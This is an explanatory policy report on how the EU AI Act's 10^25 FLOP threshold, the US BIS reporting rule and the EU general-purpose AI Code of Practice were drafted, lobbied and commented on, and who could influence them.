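Some people outside the talks argued for a lower threshold. In October Bas, writing for an organization concerned with global catastrophic risks, proposed 10^24 FLOP, which seven models exceeded at the time. He warned that a lower threshold might be harder to enforce and would cover models that pose less risk. Hacker, a law professor, also wanted 10^24, to cover GPT-3.5, Claude and Google's Bard, which he thought already posed systemic risks. He cited an estimate that compliance would cost the developers of such models about 1% of their development spending. Hacker published this on 10 December, two days after the political agreement, so he could only suggest that the Commission lower the figure later.

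### Who could reach the negotiators

Governments had the most direct influence. Their ambassadors received the drafts and could refuse a mandate, and three large states came close to removing the rules altogether. Parliament's two rapporteurs and the Commission also took part in the negotiations. The Commission's official role in a trilogue is to mediate, but it wrote the text that broke the deadlock.

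Companies had to work through these people and had plenty of access to them. *Byte by byte* (2023), by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 97 meetings on AI held by senior Commission officials in 2023. Of these, 84 were with industry and trade associations, twelve with civil society, and one with academics or research institutes. Members of Parliament registered 277 meetings on AI by mid-October, about two-thirds of them with industry. Most took place before Parliament's vote in June, before anyone was negotiating over a compute threshold. The counts also don't measure who influenced the text.

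The campaigners obtained more informative documents from the Swedish government. Meta sent member states a 134-page table in the same four-column layout as the negotiators' own working document. The first three columns held the positions of the Commission, Parliament and Council, and Meta put its suggestions in the fourth, where the negotiators would write their agreed text. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who advised Mistral, wrote that the rules on foundation models would in effect prohibit European ones. In August, the US government also sent an unofficial paper with suggested edits.

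Google's *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (October 2023) called compute and user numbers unsuitable measures of risk. Google argued that two models trained with the same FLOP can differ greatly in safety if only one developer tests carefully, and that new methods reach the same performance with less compute. User numbers, it argued, are known only after release and are hard to count when many other companies build on one model. Google wanted performance benchmarks, which it compared to crash tests for cars, but conceded that no established ones existed. It also asked that any threshold come from an expert process with evidence and consultation.

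Google got part of what it wanted. Negotiators dropped the separate tier for widely used systems, made user numbers one criterion among several, and added benchmarks to the criteria. But they kept the compute threshold and then lowered it by a factor of ten, which industry lobbying does not easily explain. Corporate Europe Observatory charged more broadly that the big companies had largely prevented the necessary rules, but that was in November, before the final deal put binding duties on the most powerful models.

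Some groups without corporate budgets also reached policymakers. Bas knew enough in October to propose wording for a threshold, and AI experts wrote to the German government on 28 November urging it not to exempt foundation models. DOT Europe's *AI Act* (2023) records that trade associations had objected publicly the day before. All of them relied on contacts or on leaks to journalists to learn what the negotiators were discussing. Someone who followed only the official publications could have written to a member of Parliament about Article 28b, but would not have known that a compute figure existed.

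### The vote on the finished text

The main defense of the procedure is that elected bodies approved the result. Parliament passed the Act on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, and the Council adopted it in May. The figure was in Article 51, where every member could read it. Congress never voted on the American figure. Private talks may also have helped to produce a law. The French, German and Italian governments dropped their opposition to binding rules within about a month, and ministers may find it easier to compromise when their first offers aren't public.

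This defense is strong for the Act as a whole but weaker for the 10^25 figure. Kutterer noted in mid-January that no official text was yet public and that Parliament had to finish by late April, its last session before the June elections. Members could propose amendments, but passing one would have reopened a 113-article deal with no time left to renegotiate it, so in practice they had to accept or reject the whole package.

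Neither Parliament nor the Council included a compute trigger in its published position, so the public had no chance to argue about both ends of a range, as it does when negotiators settle between two published positions. The full Parliament never debated 10^25 as an alternative to 10^26 or 10^24, and its negotiators agreed to the figure as part of a package that members could only accept or reject. Voters can hold those members responsible for approving the AI Act, but hardly for choosing this threshold over another.

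### The right to see a draft

In 2015 the European Ombudsman, Emily O'Reilly, who investigates complaints about the EU institutions, opened an inquiry into the transparency of trilogues. In 2016 she asked the institutions to publish each trilogue's dates, agendas and opening positions and the names of the politicians taking part. She also asked them to publish the four-column tables, but only after negotiations ended, because she accepted that negotiators need some room to bargain in private. If the institutions had fully applied her proposals to the AI Act, the public could have compared drafts after the deal but would not have had a chance to comment on the figure before it. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, the Ombudsman has also called on Parliament to consider publishing trilogue documents on its own initiative.

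The EU's General Court went further in *De Capitani v Parliament* (2018). Emilio De Capitani, a former Parliament official, had asked for the tables from ongoing negotiations, and Parliament had withheld the fourth column of two of them, which contained the provisional compromises. The Court annulled the refusal, holding that no general presumption of secrecy protects that column and that, to refuse access, an institution must show a specific and foreseeable risk of serious harm to its decision-making. The judges rejected Parliament's argument that premature disclosure would confuse people, because they thought the public was quite able to understand that a draft may change.

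The negotiations moved too quickly for a citizen to rely on this ruling in November 2023. Under the EU's access rules, an institution has 15 working days to answer a request and may extend the period. Someone who asked for the Presidency's note on 29 November, the day after it was dated, could have waited until 20 December for a first reply. The figure had changed by 6 December, and negotiators reached a deal on 8 December.

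A faster reply would still not have explained the change, because the tables contain proposed wording but not the arguments for it, and trilogue practice does not require negotiators to explain a number. A US agency that cut a proposed figure tenfold in its final rule under notice and comment would have to justify the change in writing.

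## Who commented on the proposed US reporting rule, and did it make a difference?

On 11 September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the executive order's thresholds as a proposed rule, which let anyone object to them in writing. Companies had already been subject to the thresholds for almost a year. At least 15 organizations commented, and several found real faults in the draft. BIS never published a response. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and BIS does not appear to have issued a final rule.

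### What BIS proposed

The rule would have replaced the one-off survey of January 2024 with a permanent reporting duty. It would have applied to citizens, permanent residents, anyone located in the United States, and companies and universities organized under US law, including their foreign branches. They would have had to report if they conducted a training run of more than 10^26 operations, or if they acquired or built a computing cluster that could in theory perform more than 10^20 operations per second and whose machines were linked at more than 300 gigabits per second.

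Anyone who did either of these things, or planned to within six months, would have had to email BIS every quarter, by the 15th of January, April, July and October. A company that knew in April that it would start a large run in September would have had to disclose it about five months ahead. BIS would then have sent questions, which the company would have had 30 days to answer. It would have had 14 days to fix an incomplete answer and seven to reply to requests for clarification. A company that no longer had such activities would have had to confirm this for seven more quarters before it could stop reporting.

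The questions had to cover the order's three subjects (training, weights and red-team tests) and anything else that bore on safety or national security. According to the Federal Register text, which does not include the questionnaire, the questions "may not be limited to" these topics. The quarterly email was a small task, so most of the burden depended on the questionnaire, which BIS had yet to show the public. BIS promised to keep the answers confidential, and the Defense Production Act forbids publishing them unless the president decides that withholding them would be contrary to the national defense.

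BIS kept the order's figure for models but made two changes to the test for clusters, without explaining either. As the law firm Mayer Brown (2024) pointed out, the order had set the network speed at 100 gigabits per second, so the new figure of 300 left out clusters with slower links. The draft also dropped the order's condition that the machines be in a single data center, so it could have covered linked sites that were each too small to count alone.

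The draft also counted multiplying two numbers and adding a third as two operations, so a developer who counted them as one would report half the total. It defined training to include later refinement as well as the main run, but did not say whether a developer had to add up separate runs on the same model, as the EU requires for its cumulative total.

### Thirty days and three topics

BIS closed the comment period on 11 October, 30 days after publication, the shortest period that section 709 of the Act allows. In July 2024 it had proposed changes to export controls and allowed 60 days for comments, which BIS (2024) then extended by 18 days so that people could benefit from its outreach on the proposal. The public had more than twice as long to comment on the export control changes, even though export controls are exempt from notice and comment requirements.

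BIS invited comments on every aspect of the reporting rule, but especially on how often companies should report, how it should collect and store such sensitive information, and what the thresholds should be. BIS gave no reason for choosing 10^26, which left commenters little to respond to on the thresholds. It also noted that the order dictated much of what companies had to report, so public comments could not change some parts of the rule.

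### Who wrote to BIS

Fifteen commenters are known, either because they published their letters or summaries of them, or because *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date* (Bullock, 2024) describes their comments. They are two AI companies (Anthropic and OpenAI), three trade associations, two think tanks and eight nonprofit groups, five of which work mainly on the dangers of advanced AI. None is a private individual, but the docket, the official file of comments, may hold more letters, and individuals have less reason than organizations to post a copy elsewhere. The 15 therefore show which kinds of organization took part, but not how many people did.

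Few people outside this circle seem to have noticed the proposal. Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, a research group, observed that it had received far less press than California's proposed AI safety law or the EU's AI Act, which he attributed to how dry it was. BIS expected the rule to cover at most 15 companies, the same as the number of known commenters.

Most commenters accepted that the government should collect this information. Only the Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a libertarian advocacy group, is known to have asked BIS to withdraw the rule. According to Bullock, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI objected to mandatory reporting in principle. Anthropic wanted reports every six months, more time to answer questions and clearer definitions of some terms. OpenAI wanted BIS to collect only standardized information relevant to national security.

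### How often to report

Business groups wanted fewer reports. BIS had estimated that the rule would take companies 5,000 hours a year in total, or 333 hours for each of 15 companies. That is about two weeks of one person's work every quarter. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) surveyed its members and replied that the estimate was too low, because each report would involve the teams that run computing infrastructure, build and test models, and forecast customers' needs, as well as the lawyers who support them. CCIA (2024), an association of computer, internet and telecommunications companies, also called it far too low, as did SIIA's *Establishing Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024), written on behalf of software and information companies.

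None of the three offered its own estimate. If the real burden were ten times what BIS expected and each hour cost $200, a company would spend about $670,000 a year. That is roughly half a percent of the $125 million in chip time that a single run of 10^26 operations costs at the rental price used earlier. *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024), from the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, also calls compliance costs minimal next to the cost of developing the models, but gives no figures for the comparison. SIIA also worried about start-ups, but a start-up that can pay for a run of this size can probably afford the paperwork.

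The associations had a stronger point when they asked whether a company had to describe the same cluster again every quarter. In its introduction to the rule, BIS said that a company could send a simple notice if nothing had changed, but the binding text offered a short form only to companies with no qualifying activity. BIS could have fixed this inconsistency with one sentence.

Safety groups had the opposite complaint, that important things could happen between reports. MIRI (2024), a nonprofit concerned with the long-term dangers of AI, warned that a company might start a risky run just after filing. Encode Justice's *Comment on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* cites press reports that a leading developer gave its safety team nine days to test a model, and that the team judged the model unsafe after its release. Under a quarterly schedule, BIS might not have heard of this for two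 and a half months. Palisade Research also wanted urgent reports, as did the think tank IAPS (*Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*) and the Future of Life Institute (Chaudhry, 2024, *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements*).

| Commenter | Regular reports | Reports between them |
|---|---|---|
| U.S. Chamber of Commerce | Every year | None |
| CCIA and SIIA | Every six or twelve months | None |
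| MIRI | Quarterly, adjusted as training runs get shorter or longer | Unplanned runs above the threshold, for example within a business week |
| Chaudhry | Quarterly | Unforeseen dangerous abilities, within a week |
| Palisade Research | Quarterly | Major advances with imminent defense implications, within five days |
| Encode Justice | Quarterly | At BIS's request, around large training runs and before releases |

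The two sets of requests were partly compatible. BIS could have asked for fuller reports twice a year and a short urgent notice whenever a company made an unplanned run or found an unexpected ability. That would have reduced the routine work that business groups disliked and closed the gap that worried safety groups. None of the published letters proposes this compromise, and BIS did not organize any discussion where the two sides could have reached it.

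### Whether to count computation at all

The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* opposes using compute to trigger reporting. The think tank considered compute a poor measure of risk and wanted BIS to set performance thresholds instead, updating them as models' abilities changed. It pointed out that the AI Safety Institute, also part of the Commerce Department, had already published draft guidelines for judging models by what they could do.

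That would not have worked for a rule meant to give BIS up to six months' warning of training runs, since developers can't test a model before it exists. The Center also did not name a test or a passing score. A performance test could have supplemented the compute figure by catching efficient models once developers had finished them.

Several supporters of the rule accepted much of the criticism. MIRI estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, an ability that took 10^26 operations in October 2024 would take 10^25 by the end of 2026. MIRI still thought compute was the best measure available. The Center for AI Policy supported compute as an interim threshold, and Encode Justice, a youth movement, wanted to replace or modify it as soon as possible.

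Two groups asked BIS to review its thresholds every six months, but for different reasons. Encode Justice expected smaller models to become as capable as the largest ones of 2024, which would require a lower threshold. Mozilla (2024), maker of the Firefox browser, feared that an outdated threshold would cover more and more ordinary developers, which would require a higher one. BIS seemed to lean toward Mozilla's view, since it wrote that updates might limit the number of companies covered. A promise of regular reviews would have satisfied both groups at first, without settling whether the threshold should rise or fall.

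MIRI, Mozilla, Encode Justice, the Center for Data Innovation and the three trade associations all sent letters, but none of them proposed an alternative to the 10^26 threshold, although this was the public's first formal chance to contest it. They may have had little to gain from a different number, since few companies were near the threshold and the rule only required reporting. BIS also didn't give its reasons for the figure, which probably made it harder to contest.

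The trade associations cared more about how to count compute. CCIA and SIIA both recommended the method of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include leading AI developers. A common method would have made the reports comparable, but SIIA also wanted BIS to use the Forum's method to decide which models the rule covered. Companies subject to the rule would then have written part of the test for who had to report.

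Others asked about cases that the draft had overlooked. Mozilla described an American who contributes code to an open-source project in their spare time and later finds that the model has crossed the threshold. The contributor may not know who leads the project or what it plans. The draft put the duty on whoever conducts the training run, so the contributor would probably have been excused, but the draft did not say so. Mozilla also asked when an idea becomes a "planned" activity, since a start-up may have plans for a huge model but no money to train it. The Center for Data Innovation added that questions about who owns and possesses a model's weights are hard to answer for a project with many informal contributors.

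Encode Justice found a flaw in the order's lower threshold for models trained "primarily" on biological data. If one model's training data is 60% biological, and another's is 40% biological but twice as large, the second model has trained on a third more biological data. Yet it escapes the lower threshold if "primarily" means a majority. The point was sound, but BIS had moved these models to a separate survey and could have declined to address it in this rule.

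### Who should supply the information, and what it should contain

The draft rule relied on companies to report on themselves. IAPS recommended a voluntary channel for individual employees and outside parties to report to BIS as well. Chaudhry explained that this might matter because researchers inside a company are likely to see a dangerous ability first, may fear for their jobs if they raise it, and may disagree with the official report even when nobody has acted in bad faith. Palisade Research wanted companies to tell their staff about the channel and confirm that non-disclosure agreements did not forbid using it. It also proposed that BIS interview a selection of employees every quarter.

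BIS could have accepted letters from employees without any rule, but protecting them from retaliation would probably have required a law. The trade associations did not discuss the idea in their letters. Chaudhry proposed a second check that did not depend on individuals, a national registry of large groups of advanced chips, supported by reports from chip makers and cloud providers. BIS could then have compared a developer's account of its training with records of the hardware it used. The registry and reports would have imposed a heavier duty on more companies than the order called for.

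Other comments pointed out drafting errors. The most exact is METR's *Response to proposed rule by the Bureau of Industry and Security* (2024). METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, pointed out that the rule asked companies to describe measures "to improve performance on these red-team tests". On a test of how well a model helps someone make a biological weapon, a better score means a more dangerous model. The wording came from the executive order, and METR suggested replacing "performance" with "safety". It also noted that BIS mentioned tests for biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and self-replication in the rule's introduction but left them out of the binding text.

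MIRI found a larger omission. The order required details of large clusters, but none of the four topics BIS had to ask about mentioned them. BIS could still have asked, since its list was open-ended, but the rule did not require it to. MIRI proposed adding large clusters as a fifth topic.

Some commenters seem to have seen questions that BIS had not made public. SIIA advised BIS to reword questions about pausing development, to reflect the limited role that outside evaluators play in a company's decisions, and to revise a set of performance benchmarks. The published proposal contains none of these questions, which SIIA's members had probably seen in the January 2024 survey. The public could comment on the schedule and thresholds but not on questions it had not seen.

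So it matters whom BIS would have consulted about later versions of the questionnaire. CCIA wanted open consultation on it, but with particular attention to companies likely to exceed the thresholds. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wanted BIS to meet companies that might be covered. IAPS wanted outside evaluators, civil society and other public bodies to be included in a process for developing reporting standards. The draft provided for none of these.

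### Keeping the answers safe

Business and safety groups largely agreed on security. Nobody seems to have liked the plan to use email. SIIA warned that encrypting an attachment and sending the password in a second email protects nothing if an intruder can read the inbox. METR proposed end-to-end encryption, and the Center for AI Policy proposed an encrypted file-sharing platform. All three trade associations wanted BIS to protect the reports from requests under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets people ask for government records.

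Commenters disagreed about who besides BIS should see the reports. CCIA and SIIA wanted BIS to collect as little as possible. MIRI proposed three levels of secrecy, so that other agencies could see test results and only the most dangerous technical details would be tightly restricted. IAPS suggested that BIS might act as a clearing house, passing safety information to other bodies. Mozilla hoped that some facts about training data and test results could be made available to inform later policy, but the Act's secrecy rule left BIS little room to do this.

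### Whether BIS had the power

The Americans for Prosperity Foundation argued that the Defense Production Act grants emergency powers and that AI was not an emergency. It objected especially to indefinite reporting. Bullock replied that the Act does not limit industry surveys to a single occasion, and that its definition of national defense includes critical infrastructure. BIS had surveyed the AI industry once before, in 1994. He acknowledged that the worry was old. After signing a renewal of the Act in 1992, President George H. W. Bush complained that collecting such data in peacetime would intrude on business owners.

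A BIS press release gave some support to critics who saw the reports as groundwork for regulation. *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) called the reports vital for "ensuring these technologies meet stringent standards for safety and reliability", although the rule contained no such standards.

Bullock expected no lawsuit, because only a company required to report could easily bring one and the leading developers had not objected. The comments helped show who might sue, but they were weaker evidence that the companies were content. A developer that wants good relations with the government has reason to ask for small changes and keep larger doubts to itself. The Center for AI Policy urged Congress to authorize the reports explicitly. A statute would have answered the legal objection, and a new president could not have revoked it.

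### Why BIS never answered

At the end of October 2024, Bullock thought BIS would probably adopt an amended version of the rule soon, unless the next administration changed course. Trump won the election a week later. Republicans had promised in their July platform, two months before BIS published its proposal, to repeal Biden's order. Trump repealed it on 20 January 2025, his first day in office and 101 days after the comments closed.

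BIS kept its legal power to survey the industry, which came from the Act and a 2012 executive order, but it lost the instruction to use that power on AI developers. Without a final rule, it did not have to answer the commenters. As far as the public record shows, it did not reply to METR about the faulty clause, to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce about the hours, or to the Center for Data Innovation about compute.

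The comments therefore failed the test of responsiveness, since BIS neither changed the rule because of them nor explained why it left the rule as it was. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation got the outcome it wanted, but more likely because of the election than because of its letter. BIS would probably have corrected some obvious faults in a final version, but nothing it published shows that it intended to.

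The rule failed despite its short comment period. BIS took more than ten months after the order to publish its proposal, so another 30 days for comments would have added little to the delay.

### The diffusion rule, which took comments afterwards

In the same months, BIS was preparing another rule that used a threshold of 10^26 operations. It published the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* in mid-January 2025, a week before Trump took office. The rule limited exports of advanced chips to most countries. It also controlled exports of model weights for the first time, requiring a license to send abroad the unpublished weights of models trained with 10^26 operations or more. There were exceptions for companies based in the United States and certain allied countries.

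This was an interim final rule, which takes legal effect when the agency issues it, with comments invited afterwards. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows this by exempting export controls from the notice-and-comment requirement. It also exempts them from ordinary judicial review under the Administrative Procedure Act, so a company could not ask a court to strike the rule down on the usual ground that BIS had ignored its objection. One practical argument for the exemption from notice and comment is that, if BIS announced a control months in advance, foreign buyers could stock up on chips and a developer could copy its weights to a server abroad before the rule applied. This argument does not cover the reporting rule, which nobody could have evaded in this way.

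Comments can still have an effect after a rule is in force. BIS issued its controls on advanced chips as an interim final rule in October 2022 and revised them in October 2023. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Comments to BIS on Advanced Computing IFR* (2024), written by a lobby group with reason to criticize the controls, describes the revision as responding to public comments on the first version. So BIS answered companies that commented on the chip controls, but not those that commented on the reporting proposal. It had much more reason to improve a rule it had to enforce than to answer criticism of a draft that the new president did not want.

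BIS abandoned the diffusion rule before revising it. On 13 May 2025, it announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. Public comments were due two days later, on 15 May, which was also the deadline for companies to comply with most of the rule.

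## Who shaped the EU Code of Practice, and what could they change?

Nearly a thousand participants helped to draft the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models between September 2024 and July 2025, and the text changed three times during that period. This was a much larger exercise than BIS's consultation on the US reporting rule, which closed eleven days after the EU process opened. The groups that wrote to BIS never got an answer. The Code sets out in detail what a company above the EU's compute threshold should do about its model and what it should tell the regulator. Participants could argue about almost all of these duties, but not about the threshold.

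### What the Code could decide

Article 55 of the AI Act briefly sets out these companies' extra duties, from testing the model to reporting serious incidents. It doesn't specify which tests are enough or how many days a company has to report an incident. Under Article 56, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, must therefore get a code drawn up that fills in the detail. According to the European AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024), the AI Office may invite all providers, meaning the companies that develop the models and put them on the EU market. Civil society groups, academics and other companies may "support the process".

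Signing the Code is voluntary. A company that signs can rely on it to show that it obeys the Act, and a company that refuses has to show this some other way. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in the final safety chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The Commission could also give the Code general validity across the EU if the AI Office and the AI Board, which represents the member states, judged it adequate. If there was no adequate code by August 2025, the Commission could write common rules itself. So even companies that disliked the idea of a code had a reason to take part.

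The AI Office's call gave the 10^25 threshold as background, and none of the four working groups had it on the agenda. The groups' chairs, who wrote the drafts, explained in the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) that they assumed only a few models and companies would be covered. They left questions of scope to separate guidance from the AI Office, so someone who thought the threshold caught too many models could only ask for lighter duties.

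Under the Code, signatories must run quick evaluations at "trigger points" while they develop a model. Each company chooses and justifies its own trigger points, which it may define by training compute, time or stage of development.

### Who could take part

The AI Office's call was open from 30 July to 25 August 2024, less than four weeks in the middle of the European summer holidays. Unlike BIS, which took letters from anyone, the office set conditions for each kind of applicant.

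| Applicant | What it had to show |
|---|---|
| Model providers | Existing or planned operations in the EU |
| Companies that build on the models, and trade associations | Existing or planned operations in the EU, and a legitimate interest in the Code |
| Civil society and rights-holder groups | A presence in the EU, a legitimate interest, and that they represented people whom the Code would affect |
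| Academics and independent experts | Expertise in at least one working group's subject, with no need for a presence in the EU |

Organizations also had to be in the EU's Transparency Register, its public list of lobbyists. An ordinary citizen with no expertise did not fit any of these categories. Alongside the call, the AI Office ran a consultation open to all interested parties and used the 427 submissions as a basis for the first draft. After that, only admitted participants could comment through the official channels.

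Nearly 1,000 people attended the online opening meeting on 30 September, according to the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation with the German group LobbyControl, reports that nearly 400 organizations were approved. Both figures are far higher than the known number of commenters on the US rule, even though the EU's conditions for taking part were stricter.

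### Thirteen experts and three drafts

The AI Office chose 13 academics and independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs. They were unpaid and had to declare any interests that might affect their independence. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited computer scientists in the world, chaired the group on technical ways to reduce risk, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired the one on companies' internal governance. One of Schaake's vice-chairs was Markus Anderljung, first author of the 2023 paper that gave 10^26 as an example threshold.

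The chairs had to turn the submissions into a single text. Participants were supposed to look for common ground, but the call did not provide for a vote, so the chairs decided which comments to accept. They published a first draft in mid-November 2024, and participants had until noon on 28 November to rate and comment on it measure by measure in an online form (European Commission, *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice Survey*, 2024). The chairs received 354 written submissions. A second draft followed on 19 December and received 336, and a third followed on 11 March 2025, with comments due by 30 March. The final version appeared on 10 July, ten weeks after the Act's deadline and about three weeks before the duties took effect.

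In each round, model providers also met the chairs in workshops that other participants could not attend. They had this separate access because the Code was mainly addressed to them, according to the European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024). The first workshop took place on 23 October, before any draft existed, and the European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* lists it, along with the consultation, as a basis for that draft.

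### From six-monthly reports to twelve-monthly reviews

The effect of comments is most visible in the reporting duties. The Code centers on two documents. A company's Framework describes how it assesses risks in general and which risks it will accept. A Model Report gives the evidence for one model, including why the company considers that model's risks acceptable.

Under the second draft, companies would have reported every six months on whether their Framework was adequate and whether they were following it. *Key opportunities for improvement*, an industry paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, asked the chairs to delete this provision. It argued that reporting on a fixed schedule would take engineers away from safety work to produce "redundant documentation", and that companies should instead report when a model's risks changed substantially. The paper names no author. Two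 of its phrases, about proof of compliance and reversing the burden of proof, also appear in the Google and Microsoft papers that Corporate Europe Observatory quotes, so it may come from one of those companies or from a shared draft.

The final text mostly meets this request. A company must review its Framework every 12 months, or sooner if it has reason to think the Framework no longer works. It must send the AI Office the Framework and any updates within five business days of approving them. It must also update a Model Report when something undermines the case for the model's safety, such as a serious incident or a new ability.

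The Code kept the six-month schedule only for Model Reports on a company's most capable models. A company that released such a model on 1 March would have to send the AI Office the report by that day and an update by 1 September. It could skip the update if the model had not changed, if it was going to release a more capable one within a month, or if the model was no riskier than one already shown to be safe. The exemption for unchanged models addresses the complaint US trade associations had made to BIS about describing the same cluster every quarter.

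### Outside evaluators

The industry got less on independent testing. The second draft would have required companies, on request, to give outside evaluators enough time, engineering help and computing power, and "non-restrictive" access to the model. The industry paper argued that this went far beyond normal practice, in which a few chosen testers work under strict confidentiality rules. It called for the Code to recognize other kinds of outside scrutiny after release, such as rewards for people who report flaws.

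Soder and Oueslati (2025), in *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better*, called independent assessment before release arguably the most contentious measure of the process. They compared relying on internal testing to letting companies write and grade their own exams, and pointed out that EU law already requires independent checks of syringes and boilers. They also argued on economic grounds that a start-up building a product on a large company's model usually cannot demand proof that the model is safe, so without outside testing the start-up carries the risk. They proposed that the Code require outside assessment by default and exempt a company only if a four-week search found no qualified assessor.

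The third draft had already moved in this direction. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, thought the draft's safeguards were much weaker overall than the first draft's, but welcomed changes that made it harder for companies to excuse themselves from outside assessment. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarizes the final text as requiring independent evaluators to assess the model unless it is already proven comparably safe or the company cannot find evaluators after reasonable efforts. The second exception resembles what Soder and Oueslati proposed, while the first gives companies another way to avoid outside assessment. A company that uses no outside evaluator must justify this to the AI Office in its Model Report.

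Evaluators also get substantial access, including to the model's internal calculations and to versions with the fewest safety restrictions. The companies objected but did not prevent this, although their own staff still choose the evaluators.

### How discrimination left the mandatory list

Companies had more success with the list of risks. The first draft listed large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk, as the law firm DLA Piper (2024) noted. The second draft divided risks into systemic ones, which companies had to assess, and others that they could consider. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, which saw confidential papers that Google and Microsoft had sent to member states, both companies asked in identical wording for "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to move to the optional category. The third draft moved it there.

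The Act's text supports arguments both for and against treating discrimination as a systemic risk. It defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. A small model trained on skewed data can also treat people unfairly, so one can argue that discrimination isn't specific to the most advanced models. However, the Act's preamble includes harmful bias and discrimination among its examples of systemic risk. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) objected to the draft's narrow reading of the definition, in which high-impact capabilities have to cause the risk.

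Fortune (2025) and ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025) reported that in March 2025 a group of members of Parliament who had worked on the Act wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology. They accused the drafters of "completely reinterpreting and narrowing a legal text" that Parliament and Council had agreed, and called this dangerous and undemocratic. The Code could not change the law, and under the third draft's preamble, a gap in the Code did not release companies from assessing a risk. But the gap would still have mattered, because a company that followed the Code would have a ready defense.

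The final version restores a little of what the third draft took out. Companies must always assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control, large-scale cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. Non-discrimination is among the examples they must draw on when identifying their model's other risks, but they decide whether it counts as a systemic risk for that model.

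The matching phrases are strong evidence that Google and Microsoft coordinated, and the third draft did what they asked. The phrases are weaker evidence that the request caused the change, because the chairs could have reached the same reading of the definition on their own. In their opening statement to that draft, the chairs thank participants for feedback that led to "substantial changes", but do not say which comments led to which changes.

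### The charge of privileged access

Corporate Europe Observatory complained more broadly about access to the chairs. It reported that fifteen US companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Amazon and OpenAI, made up nearly half of the list for the provider workshops. The AI Office had promised all participants the minutes, but people involved told the investigators they never received any.

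Other participants attended large online meetings, where they could react with emojis but could not unmute themselves or write comments. They submitted questions in advance through a voting tool, and the AI Office normally took up the ten most popular. The European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* describes the same kind of meeting as a chance to give feedback aloud and question the chairs. Both accounts may be accurate, since some people could apply for speaking slots, but participants complained that the deadline for applying sometimes passed before they had seen the document under discussion.

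Writers' and rights groups had similar complaints. In *EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice procedures* (2025), the European Writers' Council called the procedures flawed and favorable to the AI industry. Its secretary general had asked for a full list of participants and, when she didn't get one, wrote down the names on her screen to look for allies. Reporters Without Borders left the process. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft, when, according to one participant, officials told them that only minor changes were still possible.

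The campaigners also examined the consultants the Commission had hired to help run the process. Wavestone, the lead firm, had won a partner award from Microsoft. Accenture, which works with several model providers, had bought the second firm, Intellera. The third, the think tank CEPS, had large technology companies among its paying members. Insiders said the consultants handled logistics but also summarized written comments for the drafters, which would have given them some influence over what the chairs read. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the investigators that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest but may be a problem from a democratic point of view. Kroet (2025) reported in June, in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, that campaigners were taking the matter to the European Ombudsman.

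Much of this account comes from anonymous participants and a campaign group, but the Commission itself announced the separate workshops. Complaints continued to the end. Nemitz and Oueslati (June 2025) wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission had given a few leading US companies privileged access in the final stage of drafting.

The Commission and the AI Office did not reply to Corporate Europe Observatory before it published. The Commission described the process as inclusive in its *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* and credited the AI Office with guaranteeing that all participants had the information they needed. The chairs wrote in the third draft that they were trying to be as transparent as possible, and they planned the extra meetings with civil society and with companies that build on the models. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain,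 who took part, thought one could see the arrangement as a compromise, because the Act did not require the AI Office to include civil society. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) found some praise for how many people the process had included, though even those who praised it thought its speed and technical difficulty kept people out.

### The companies' complaint, and their leverage

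The companies thought they were the ones at a disadvantage. In January 2025, Google told the Commission in a private meeting that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers. This was true in numbers, since the list for the provider workshops had just over 30 names and the AI Office had approved nearly 400 organizations. Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper. In April, the US government's mission to the EU also wrote to the Commission to oppose the Code (Euronews, 2025).

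The industry paper's legal complaint was that the draft covered too much. It objected, for example, to evaluating a model for every relevant way someone might later build it into a product, because the Act has separate rules for products. It also objected to a commitment to spend a fixed percentage of engineering hours. The final measure on resources has no percentage and requires only "appropriate" staff, money and computing power. Companies and members of Parliament both accused the chairs of departing from the Act, but in opposite directions. This does not show that the chairs got the balance right, because the two sides objected to different parts of the text.

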